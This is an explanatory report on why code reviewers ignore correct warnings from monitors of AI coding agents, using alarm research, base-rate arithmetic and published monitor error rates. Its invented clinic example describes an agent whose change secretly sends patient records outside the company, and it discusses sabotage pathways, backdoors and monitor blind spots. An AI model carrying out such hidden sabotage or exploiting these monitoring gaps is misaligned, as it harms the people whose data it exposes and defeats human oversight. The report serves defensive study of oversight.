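# Why Human Reviewers Ignore Correct Warnings About Sabotaged AI-Generated Code

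## How a warning about an agent's code reaches a reviewer

A growing share of software comes from coding agents, AI systems that plan, write and run code with little step-by-step direction. A person usually decides whether to accept an agent's code, and an automatic monitor may warn that person about anything suspicious in it. Even when the monitor correctly flags sabotaged code, the person can still accept it. Researchers found people ignoring correct warnings in control rooms, cockpits and web browsers long before coding agents existed, and much of the evidence on the problem comes from those settings.

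### Agents, changes, reviewers and monitors

A coding agent takes a goal and works towards it, while simpler programming assistants complete the line a developer is typing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own, using tools and interacting with its environment, which excludes auto-completion. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Half of them used an agent every day, and the most common agent was Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic.

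An agent submits its edits to the codebase, a program's source files, as a set called a change, which a human reviewer must accept or reject. The change is often presented as a pull request, a web page that shows the edited lines beside the old ones, with a description, test results and room for comments.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that code review finds faults, spreads knowledge of the code through a team and gives an organisation a point of control. Review of agent-written code is often less independent than review of human-written code. In the public projects analysed on GitHub, a code-hosting site, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. More than half of the agent-written pull requests merged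 (accepted into the codebase) in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen towards the roughly 14% found for human-written ones. Someone will therefore usually see a warning now, but that person is often the developer who set the task and wants the result.

A monitor is an automatic system that inspects an agent's work and issues warnings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that judges an agent's actions, such as running a command or sending data to a website, before they take effect. An AI model reads the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass re-examines whatever the first flagged. If the monitor refuses an action, the agent is told and looks for a safer route.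 After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and calls a person. A monitor can also inspect a finished change and post its warning on the pull request, where the reviewer will see it.

Here, sabotage means a change that does its assigned job and also does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 defines sabotage more broadly, as an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation using that access, on its own initiative, to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises risk. METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists eight sabotage pathways in its review of that report. One is the backdoor, a concealed way into a system that an agent leaves in code.

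The word "sabotage" implies a purpose, and purposes are hard to establish. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it oversteps while trying to help, it makes an honest mistake, it follows hostile instructions planted in something it has read, or it pursues a goal of its own. As of March 2026, the company had not seen a model pursue its own goal in practice. A reviewer does not need to know which reason applies, because the right response to a harmful change is to reject it, whatever the cause.

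### One change, from edit to decision

In an invented example, a developer at a company that makes appointment software for medical clinics asks a coding agent to let patients download their appointment history. The agent reads the relevant files, writes the download function and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software does what it should. The tests check only that the download works, and they all pass. The agent then opens a pull request with eleven edited files and a tidy description.

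The change also sends a copy of every downloaded history to an address outside the company.

The monitor compares the edits with the task and posts a correct warning that the change sends patient records to an outside address and that nothing in the task calls for this. The warning also identifies the lines responsible. The reviewer now has the agent's description, passing test results, comments from two or three other automatic tools, the warning, and four more pull requests in the queue. The reviewer can reject the change, ask for the lines to be removed, pass the question to a security colleague, or merge. If the reviewer merges, the records start to leave the company despite the correct warning.

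### What a monitor gets right and wrong

Every change is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either warns or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Monitor is silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Three ratios follow from the table:

- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)
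- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

In Anthropic's tests, the complete auto mode system let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones, a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Its hit rate was therefore 83%, though this is a rough figure because there were so few dangerous actions. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all changes that are harmful. It drops as harmful changes become rarer, so it can't be calculated from the hit rate and false alarm rate alone.

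Reviewers nevertheless come to know a monitor's precision. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that people who work with an alarm can form a fair idea of how often it turns out to be right, but not of its hit rate or false alarm rate. A reviewer who opens forty warnings and finds thirty-eight groundless has learned something about the monitor's precision but nothing about the harmful changes it missed.

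Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting as a warning advises, from reliance, which is taking no action as long as no warning appears. A reviewer complies by holding back the clinic change because of the warning, and relies on the monitor by merging an unflagged change after a light read. In theory, false alarms should damage only compliance (the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often to warnings after many false ones), and misses should damage only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an alarm prone to false alarms affected both. Their 32 students had to keep a target centred with a joystick and also report when a gauge left its safe range, most of them with an alarm to help. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms steered worse even while it was silent, a sign that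 they were watching the gauge themselves. If the same holds for code, a monitor with many false alarms also makes reviewers put more effort into unflagged changes.

A person who hears a remote smoke detector can only heed it or ignore it. Manzey and colleagues note that people with access to the underlying evidence can also cross-check a warning, which means testing it against independent evidence before deciding how to respond. Code reviewers can almost always do this, because they can read the flagged lines. But reading them takes time from other work, so a reviewer who feels sure that a warning is right, or sure that it is wrong, probably won't check.

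### The five steps a correct warning must survive

Researchers in several fields have divided the path from warning to action into stages. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* gives security designers a checklist of the points at which a person may fail to respond. It builds on a model from research on warnings that Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, turned into a list of questions, such as whether users notice the warning, know what it means and believe it. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, describe a similar sequence for public alerts about a nuclear accident, in which people hear the warning, understand it, believe it, see themselves as at risk, decide what to do and act. For code review, the stages reduce to five: the reviewer has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, check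 it and act on it.

In Cranor's scheme, noticing a warning means turning to it and staying with it long enough to take it in. A reviewer may overlook the clinic warning because it sits beneath other tools' comments, or may see a yellow box and scroll on. Egelman and colleagues lured 60 participants in a supposed shopping study to fake phishing sites. Of the participants whose browser interrupted them with a warning, 79% heeded it, compared with one of the ten whose browser showed a warning without interrupting them. The quieter warning also recommended no course of action, so inattention may not explain the whole gap. The participants were members of the public shopping online, not programmers at work.

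The next risk is that the reviewer misunderstands the warning. The reviewer has to understand what it means and know what to do about it, which Cranor treats separately. If the monitor's warning had been only "unexpected outbound request", the reviewer might have taken it for a remark about coding style or a settings problem that belongs to another team.

A reviewer who understands a warning may still not believe it. Believing it means thinking it is probably true of this change. Reviewers who don't believe a warning dismiss it, often because of the monitor's record. Cranor suggests that experts may be more inclined to second-guess a security warning and conclude, sometimes wrongly, that the risk is small. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues observe in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that even experts dismiss warnings they understand because they find them unimportant. Mileti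 and Peek describe a stage in which people come to see themselves as at risk. Similarly, a reviewer may accept that agents sometimes send data where they should not but doubt that this one has.

Cranor's list has no separate stage for checking, but code review should have one because the evidence is so easy to reach. Disaster research supports this, since Mileti and Peek report that most people who receive a warning actively look for more information instead of waiting for it. Reviewers do not need to fully believe the warning at this point, only to doubt the code enough to think it worth a look. The check can fail because the reviewer skips it or consults evidence that cannot settle the matter. Rerunning the clinic project's tests would fail in the second way, because they would pass again without testing where the records go.

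The last stage is action, which fails when the reviewer approves the code despite the evidence. Under Cranor's framework, this can happen because the reviewer cares more about finishing the main task than about the risk, or lacks the authority or skill to do what the warning advises. It can also result from a lapse, as when a reviewer plans to have the lines removed after the release and then forgets.

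Losses at each step multiply. Suppose each of the five steps lets through nine out of ten of the correct warnings that reach it. Then only about 59% (0.9⁵) end in the right decision, though no single step looks bad. These figures are invented, and the model is too simple. Cranor cautions that people may omit or repeat steps, and a reviewer who rejects the clinic change on sight has skipped the check without harm. Still, the arithmetic shows why repairing one step, such as by making the warning more prominent, may achieve less than its designer hopes.

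The merged code doesn't show where the warning failed, because it is the same whether the reviewer overlooked the warning or read, checked and overruled it. For this reason, Egelman and colleagues had participants think aloud and then fill in a questionnaire, and a study of code reviewers would need something similar.

### Three failures that look alike

Discussions of human oversight often run together three different ways of letting harm through.

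When no warning appears, a reviewer can read a sabotaged change and not see the harm. Of the developers whom Wu and colleagues asked about reviewing agent-written code, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and 55% had difficulty with changes that are large or span many files. These figures reflect reported difficulty with ordinary code and do not measure how often reviewers miss deliberate harm.

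A developer can also approve a routine prompt unread. Agents often ask permission to act, and most of the requests are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. The company also had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job in which one permission prompt was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with a monitor. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so developers guarding their own systems might do better. No monitor had flagged the command, so only its text set the dangerous prompt apart from the others.

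Dismissing a specific, correct warning is different from missing sabotage in a long change or losing focus during a run of identical requests. The monitor has already located the harm, and the reviewer's difficulty is in judging whether that particular warning is right.

Some evidence suggests that people are not equally careful across different kinds of decisions. The Claude Code users who approve nearly every permission prompt reject 39% of the agent's plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is not statistically significant, although a sample of this size could hide a moderate one. Developers who habitually inspected the edited lines were less likely to approve some of the riskier action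 types without reading them, so the two kinds of care are at least partly related.

Evidence about any one of these failures is therefore only indirect evidence about the others. The 13.6% is not an estimate of how often reviewers would heed a correct warning, which could be higher or lower. It could be higher because a reviewer who would never have found the copied patient records alone may see them at once when a warning points to the line. It could be lower because a reviewer who reads every line of the change and reaches the same place may still find the agent's explanation reasonable and dismiss the warning.

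## Why most warnings are false when sabotage is rare

A monitor's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, falls as harmful changes become rarer. If agents seldom produce such changes, most warnings will be false even when the monitor is very accurate.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought this point into computer security, using a medical test as its first example. The test gives the right answer for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who don't, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also comes back positive for 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. People who guess the chance that a positive result is correct tend to ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake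 called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson studied intrusion detection systems, programs that search a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 20 of the million records should trigger an alarm. Even if a detector catches all 20, its false alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are genuine. These inputs were reasonable guesses, because real counts of break-ins were hard to get. Axelsson also expected security staff to start ignoring alarms well before the share of genuine ones fell that low, but had to infer this from studies of power stations and other industrial plants.

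### Calculating precision

Suppose a monitor inspects N changes. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then b × N changes are harmful, and the monitor flags h × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N changes are harmless, and the monitor flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the correct warnings by all warnings cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

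This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to use in the form of odds, here the number of correct warnings for each false one:

correct warnings ÷ false warnings = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (h ÷ f)

Before any warning, the odds that a change is harmful are b ÷ (1 − b), and a warning multiplies them by h ÷ f. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful changes and flags 1% of harmless ones, a warning from it multiplies the odds by 80. That is strong evidence, but it raises odds of 1 to 10,000 to only 1 to 125.

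The formula also shows that reducing false alarms can improve precision much more than reducing misses. Raising the hit rate from 80% to 100%, the maximum, increases the odds that a warning is correct by only a quarter. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases those odds tenfold.

### An example with published error rates

Anthropic reports that the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode has a false alarm rate of 0.4% and misses 17% of dangerous actions. Those rates give the following results for a million actions.

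| Share of actions that are harmful | Correct warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 8 | about 4,000 | 0.2% |

The number of false warnings hardly changes from row to row because nearly all the actions are harmless in every case, but the number of correct warnings falls as harmful actions become rarer. A warning from this system is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 1 in 200 actions is harmful.

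The classifier can still be useful even though most of its warnings are false. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, about 1 in 6 flagged actions is harmful, compared with about 1 in 5,900 unflagged ones. A flagged action is therefore roughly a thousand times more likely to be harmful than an unflagged one.

The table combines rates from different datasets. The 10,000 ordinary actions were tool calls (individual commands and requests) by agents working for Anthropic employees, while the 52 dangerous ones came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few dangerous actions, the miss rate is uncertain, but an error in it would affect precision much less than an error in the false alarm rate. If the system missed nothing, precision at 1 in 1,000 would rise only from 17% to 20%, while doubling the false alarm rate to 0.8% would cut precision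 to about 9%. Both rates also depend on the cases in the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of the others.

A more serious limitation is that the rates are for individual actions, not whole changes. Auto mode's classifier doesn't judge edits to the project's own files, which people can examine later through version control. In the clinic example, a different monitor, with different error rates, would therefore have to catch the edit that copies patient records at the pull request. The 0.4% false-alarm rate also can't be applied directly to whole changes. If an agent takes 50 classified actions while preparing a harmless change, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%.

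The figures for OpenAI's comparable system for its coding agent Codex are similar. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that rules on requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works. This agent approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample of internal traffic and denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour. If all the requests in the sample were harmless, its false alarm rate is 0.9%. Its precision would then be about 9% if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful.

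The sandbox helps precision. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no ruling. The other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied seven. If all the harmful actions were among those 720, the base rate there would be about fourteen times the rate for all actions. Removing items that can do little harm before the monitor sees them therefore raises precision without improving the monitor, but only if the removed items really are harmless.

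### Trading misses for false alarms

A monitor that warns more readily catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Auto mode's quick pass, which gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, warns readily. Used alone, it misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a million actions would produce 934 correct warnings and about 84,900 false ones, so about 1% of the warnings would be correct.

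The slow pass adds step-by-step reasoning. With the same figures, it clears about 80,900 of the quick pass's false alarms and wrongly clears 104 harmful actions. About 1 in 92 of the actions it receives is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 at the start. Precision rises to 17% because the slow pass has this much higher base rate and keeps 89% of the harmful actions but fewer than 5% of the harmless ones.

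The slow pass helps only if it can distinguish cases that the quick pass could not. If it repeated the same judgements, it would confirm every false alarm and precision would stay at 1%. Anthropic's two passes receive the same material and differ only in the final instruction, so the improvement comes from the reasoning. The slow pass also can't recover anything that the quick pass missed. In most of the full system's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

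A reviewer can sometimes miss fewer faulty changes without raising more false alarms. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 accept or reject 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Stricter tests and a later recheck classed 55 of the changes as faulty and 35 as sound. The model rejected 18 of the faulty changes at low effort and 29 at medium effort, and it wrongly rejected two sound changes at each setting. Moving from low to medium effort raised the average cost of a review from about 4 cents to 9 cents. High effort caught only one more faulty change than medium.

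### How often AI review tools are wrong

Shen and colleagues measured error rates for whole changes. At medium effort, the model caught 53% of the faulty changes and rejected 6% of the sound ones. About 1 in 6 Django changes that pass the usual tests are faulty according to the stricter tests. At that base rate, roughly 65% of the model's rejections would be correct. If the model detected sabotage with the same error rates, and 1 change in 1,000 were sabotaged, fewer than 1% of its rejections would be correct.

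That second figure is only an illustration. The faults were ordinary mistakes, and deliberate harm might be easier or harder to detect. The false alarm rate is based on only two wrong rejections out of 35, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. And for 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the task may never have required what the failing test checked, so some of the model's apparent misses may have been correct decisions. Even so, the contrast between 65% and 1% doesn't depend on the exact rates. A tool can be fairly reliable at finding bugs, which are common, and still be wrong nearly every time it warns of sabotage.

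Most other studies score a tool's individual comments. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ran several tools on 200 real pull requests and counted a comment as correct if it matched one of 1,505 comments that experts had verified. Precision, the share of a tool's comments that were correct, was 28% for Codex, which found only 5% of the verified problems. For Claude Code's review command, precision was 7% to 16%, depending on the underlying model. With one model, Claude Code left about 30 comments on each pull request, and fewer than one in thirteen matched. These figures probably understate precision, since a valid comment that the experts hadn't listed counted as wrong.

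Li and colleagues' own tool reached 25% to 38%, and they credit much of this to a final filter. The filter receives only the edited lines and the draft comments, and it deletes any comment those lines contradict. Like auto mode's slow pass, it can remove false alarms but can't add new warnings. The tool also differs from the other tools in how it chooses files and searches the code, so it's hard to say how much of its advantage comes from the filter.

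AI review looks better when judged by developers' reactions than by the benchmark, but still not good. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI review tool, to which developers had replied. The developers rejected 56.3% of them. In 43.3% of those rejections, or about 24% of all the comments studied, the reported problem did not exist. Many of the other rejections concerned deliberate design choices or matters of taste. The study excluded comments without replies, which made up more than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects. If developers quietly fix what they agree with and reply mainly to object, the true share of false reports is lower. The data end in September 2025, and acceptance had been rising by about half a percentage point a month.

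*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's review tool led to a code change. The share was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examines a tool built on an older model at the appliance maker Beko, where developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. The average time to close a pull request meanwhile rose from under six hours to more than eight. These percentages are not quite measures of precision because, as *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cautions, applying an edit or closing a discussion does not establish that anyone repaired a real fault.

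A tool can also miss most of the defects in the code it reviews even when most of its comments are useful. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to score tools on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. The judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems in that test found about a third. Newer models do much better on a different set of bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments. However, every change in both tests contained a known defect, so neither test measures the false alarm rate on clean changes.

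All this evidence concerns ordinary code quality. Developers who judge a tool by its everyday comments learn how often it is right about common problems, which tells them little about how much to trust its rare warnings of sabotage.

### When a check is worth its cost

A warning can be worth checking even if it is probably false. Let p be the warning's precision, L the loss that a check would prevent if the warning is right, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

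p × L > c

which means that precision must exceed c ÷ L. This assumes that a check always exposes the harm. If it did so only half the time, the left side would be half as large.

In the clinic example, suppose that the reviewer takes 15 minutes to trace where the patient records go, at a cost of $25, and that a leak would cost the company $1 million. Suppose also that 1 change in 100,000 is harmful and that the monitor of whole changes has the error rates in the table above, so its precision is 0.2%. The company should still want every warning checked, because each $25 check prevents an expected loss of about $2,000. Checking would break even at a precision of 1 in 40,000.

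A leak might cost the reviewer the equivalent of $5,000 in blame and damaged prospects, rather than $1 million. The check still costs the reviewer $25, because the 15 minutes come out of an already full working day. The expected personal benefit is only $10, so it is rational for the reviewer to ignore the warning.

Ignoring each later warning is also rational, as long as the warnings all look alike. Manzey and colleagues point out that someone who knows only an alarm's precision should, in theory, either answer every alarm or ignore them all, though people often do neither. If all the company's reviewers ignored the warnings, they would save about 1,000 hours of checking, worth $100,000, across a million changes. Even if none of them was careless, they would also merge eight harmful changes that the monitor had correctly flagged, at a possible cost of $8 million.

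OpenAI applies a similar rule when deciding which comments its review tool should make. In the 2025 post, Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of a correct comment against the effort of verifying it and the harm done by a false alarm. They prioritized precision, accepting that the tool would miss more problems, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. During training, when no person reads the output, they allow automatic checks to be over-sensitive. Auto mode can also tolerate low precision because a false alarm usually leads only to a retry by the agent.

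Putting precision first makes sense for ordinary bugs but less sense for sabotage, where a single miss may be very expensive. By the company's figures, even the quick pass's extra warnings would be worth checking. If 1 change in 1,000 were harmful, using the quick pass alone would add about 81,000 warnings per million changes, 104 of them correct. Each check would prevent an expected loss of nearly $1,300, but the checks would take more than 20,000 hours, about a year's work for ten people. A company that can't spare those hours has to choose which warnings to show.

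A cheaper check helps both the company and the reviewer. If the warning names the lines and the outside address, the reviewer might need only half a minute to see whether it is right. The check then costs about 83 cents, so the same $10 of expected personal benefit gives the reviewer enough reason to do it.

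## How people respond to alarms that are often false

A busy reviewer can have good reason to ignore a warning that is probably false. In experiments, people respond less to alarms that are often false, but many don't follow the policy with the best expected outcome. Their behaviour also changes a lot when they can look at the evidence behind an alarm.

The cry-wolf effect, the weaker response to warnings after many false ones, takes its name from the fable of a shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming when he shouts. (A response can also weaken through repetition alone, even if every alarm is true.)

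Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when a high share of warnings were true, and mostly slowly when the share was low. At intermediate shares, response times clustered into a fast group and a slow group. Manzey and colleagues place the shift between two of the levels tested, with mostly fast responses when 39% of warnings were true and mostly slow ones when 25% were.

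Getty and colleagues judged the participants' strategies essentially optimal for the experiment's payoffs. People who kept tracking while a doubtful warning sounded were doing what the bonuses rewarded, so their slow answers were not a sign of carelessness. Code reviewers have a similar incentive if their employer counts the changes they merge and rarely notices when they catch a bad one.

A slow response to an alarm matters less in code review than in a control room. If a reviewer takes an hour to reach a warning, the delay does little harm as long as the change stays unmerged. Evidence about how often people respond to alarms is therefore more relevant to code review than evidence about how quickly they respond.

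### Answering all, some or none of the alarms

Someone who knows only an alarm's precision and can't check it does best by responding every time or never, because they can't pick out the true alarms. If a needless response is as bad as a missed danger, responding every time becomes the better policy once precision exceeds 50%. That threshold is lower when a missed danger is the worse of the two errors and higher when a needless response is.

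Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a mentally demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, a strategy called probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms are true, for example, a person using this strategy answers about a quarter of them. The other 10% or so of the students answered all of the alarms or none.

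The alarms came in three levels of urgency, each with its own coloured light and cockpit sound. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation on the same experiment, reports that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

The cost of matching is easy to calculate. Let p be the alarm's precision and q the share of alarms that a person answers, choosing at random. Then

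share of correct decisions = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If 25% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 25% of them, matching their response rate to the rate of true alarms, they decide correctly 62.5% of the time and catch a quarter of the dangers. Ignoring every alarm would be correct 75% of the time but miss every danger. When a miss does far more harm than a needless response, as with sabotage, matching is better than ignoring every alarm but much worse than responding to all of them.

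Matching would undo most of a good monitor's work. Take a monitor with the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode, and suppose that it sends its warnings to human reviewers and that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Its precision is then 17%, so reviewers who matched would follow 17% of its warnings. If they couldn't tell the correct warnings from the false ones, they would follow 17% of the correct ones too. The monitor catches 83% of harmful actions, so monitor and reviewers together would stop

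0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 14%

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the monitor would miss 170, and the reviewers would dismiss correct warnings about another 689. A monitor that missed nothing would raise the share of harmful actions stopped from 14% to only 20%, because its precision would still be 20%. Cutting the original monitor's false alarm rate by 90% would raise the share stopped to 56%.

The 17% response rate is a prediction from the theory of matching, not a measurement of code reviewers. It is also pessimistic, because it applies to people who can't check whether an alarm is correct, and reviewers can read the flagged lines. Manzey and colleagues tested how much being able to check alarms changes people's responses.

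### Four experiments on checking alarms

The 256 students in these experiments acted as operators in a simulated chemical plant. About six containers of product a minute passed a control station, where an automatic system showed a green light to indicate a sound container and a red light to indicate a faulty one. Participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, which also earned points. A correct decision about a container gained two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the error was a needless rework or a missed fault.

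The alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% in every group. The researchers changed only the base rate of faulty containers, from 5% in one group to 81% in another, which raised the alarm's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, from 10% to 90%. All participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision. They then saw the alarm's actual counts of hits, misses and false alarms, so ignorance of its record can't explain what they did afterwards.

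The first 56 students had no way to check an alarm and could only obey it or ignore it. By the second half of the session, those whose alarm had a precision of 10% answered about 16% of its warnings, while those with a precision of 70% or 90% answered almost all. Most of the students, 35 of the 56, either answered or ignored at least nine alarms in ten, so the individual records did not look like probability matching, although the averages at the lower levels of precision did.

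When half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 students ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered some tended to answer more than they would have by matching their response rate to the share of true alarms, for example 66% of alarms when half were true. Ignoring alarms was sensible under the scoring rules, and the groups with fewer true alarms also completed more arithmetic, but a person who ignores nine alarms in ten catches very few faults.

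Matching was thus much less common here than in Bliss's experiment. The practice session and the exact counts may have pushed people towards all-or-nothing policies, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. In a company where all reviewers match, every correct warning has the same modest chance of being answered, but where some reviewers ignore every warning and others answer every one, the outcome depends on who receives it.

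Manzey and colleagues then gave 80 other students a way to check the alarms. Students could open a menu and inspect an image of the container, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic but always showed whether the alarm was right. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response at every precision from 10% to 70%, while at 90% students more often obeyed the alarm without checking. Of the 32 students whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second half of the session, and none ignored as many as nine in ten.

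Students made the best decisions when the alarms were least reliable. They decided correctly after 98% of alarms when only 10% of alarms were correct, compared with 87% when 90% were correct, because they checked the unreliable alarm but trusted the reliable one. But checking reduced the amount of work they completed. In the groups where 50% or fewer of the alarms were correct, students completed an average of about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 when they had no way to check.

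Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check mainly when an alarm was as likely to be true as false, because an alarm that is wrong 90% of the time leaves no more doubt than one that is right 90% of the time. Yet students accepted a 10% risk of a needless rework but not a 10% risk of passing a faulty container, although they lost two points for either error. The researchers suggest that the chemical plant setting may have made missing a fault feel worse, or that people find it easier to excuse an error made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

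Making the check slower had little effect. Another 60 students had to inspect two readings, which took about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat less often overall, but their checking varied with the alarms' precision in the same way. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Extra work had a larger effect. A final group of 60 students had the eight-second check and also had to exchange coolant between tanks by opening and closing valves in the right order. At a precision of 10%, ignoring alarms became the most common response, and three of the 12 students at that level ignored more than 90% of alarms. At 70%, students now mostly obeyed without checking.

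| Precision | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Divided | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Divided | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Obey | Check | Check | Obey |
| 90% | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey |

The table shows the most common response in each group. Code review resembles the columns with a check, which suggests that reviewers won't necessarily ignore warnings just because many are false.

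These results should be applied to code reviewers with caution, for several reasons. At the lowest precision tested, 10%, a student who checked every alarm found a real fault about once in ten checks. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with auto mode's error rates has a precision of 2%, and a reviewer would find a real problem about once in 50 checks. The students' checks also took seconds and always showed whether there was a fault, whereas tracing where the clinic's patient records go might take 15 minutes and leave some doubt. Finally, a student could obey an alarm with a few clicks, while a reviewer who rejects a change may have to explain the decision to a colleague and wait for a new version.

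### Whether false alarms also affect behaviour between alarms

False alarms could change what people do when the monitor is silent as well as when it warns. In an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), people only partly adjusted to a warning's quality and kept responding even to warnings that carried no information. Meyer then suggested separating compliance, which is how people respond to a warning, from reliance, which is how they act when there is no warning. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) set out the distinction in full.

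The reasoning is that an alarm and a silence are separate evidence. False alarms make an alarm weaker evidence, so they should reduce only compliance, while misses make silence weaker evidence, so they should reduce only reliance. A person who kept the two apart would doubt an over-sensitive monitor's warnings but still trust its silence.

Dixon and colleagues tested this directly in an experiment where students steered a target while watching a gauge. One group had a perfect alarm. Another had an alarm that sounded for all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. A third had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The fourth group had no alarm. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

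Missed failures affected students as Meyer's account predicts. Students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge more closely, but when the alarm sounded they answered it as fast as students with a perfect alarm, in about 0.4 seconds. Students who got false alarms took 1.7 seconds to answer a true one, longer than the 0.9 seconds that students without an alarm took to respond to the same failures. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms, so the delay probably came from checking the gauge before they answered.

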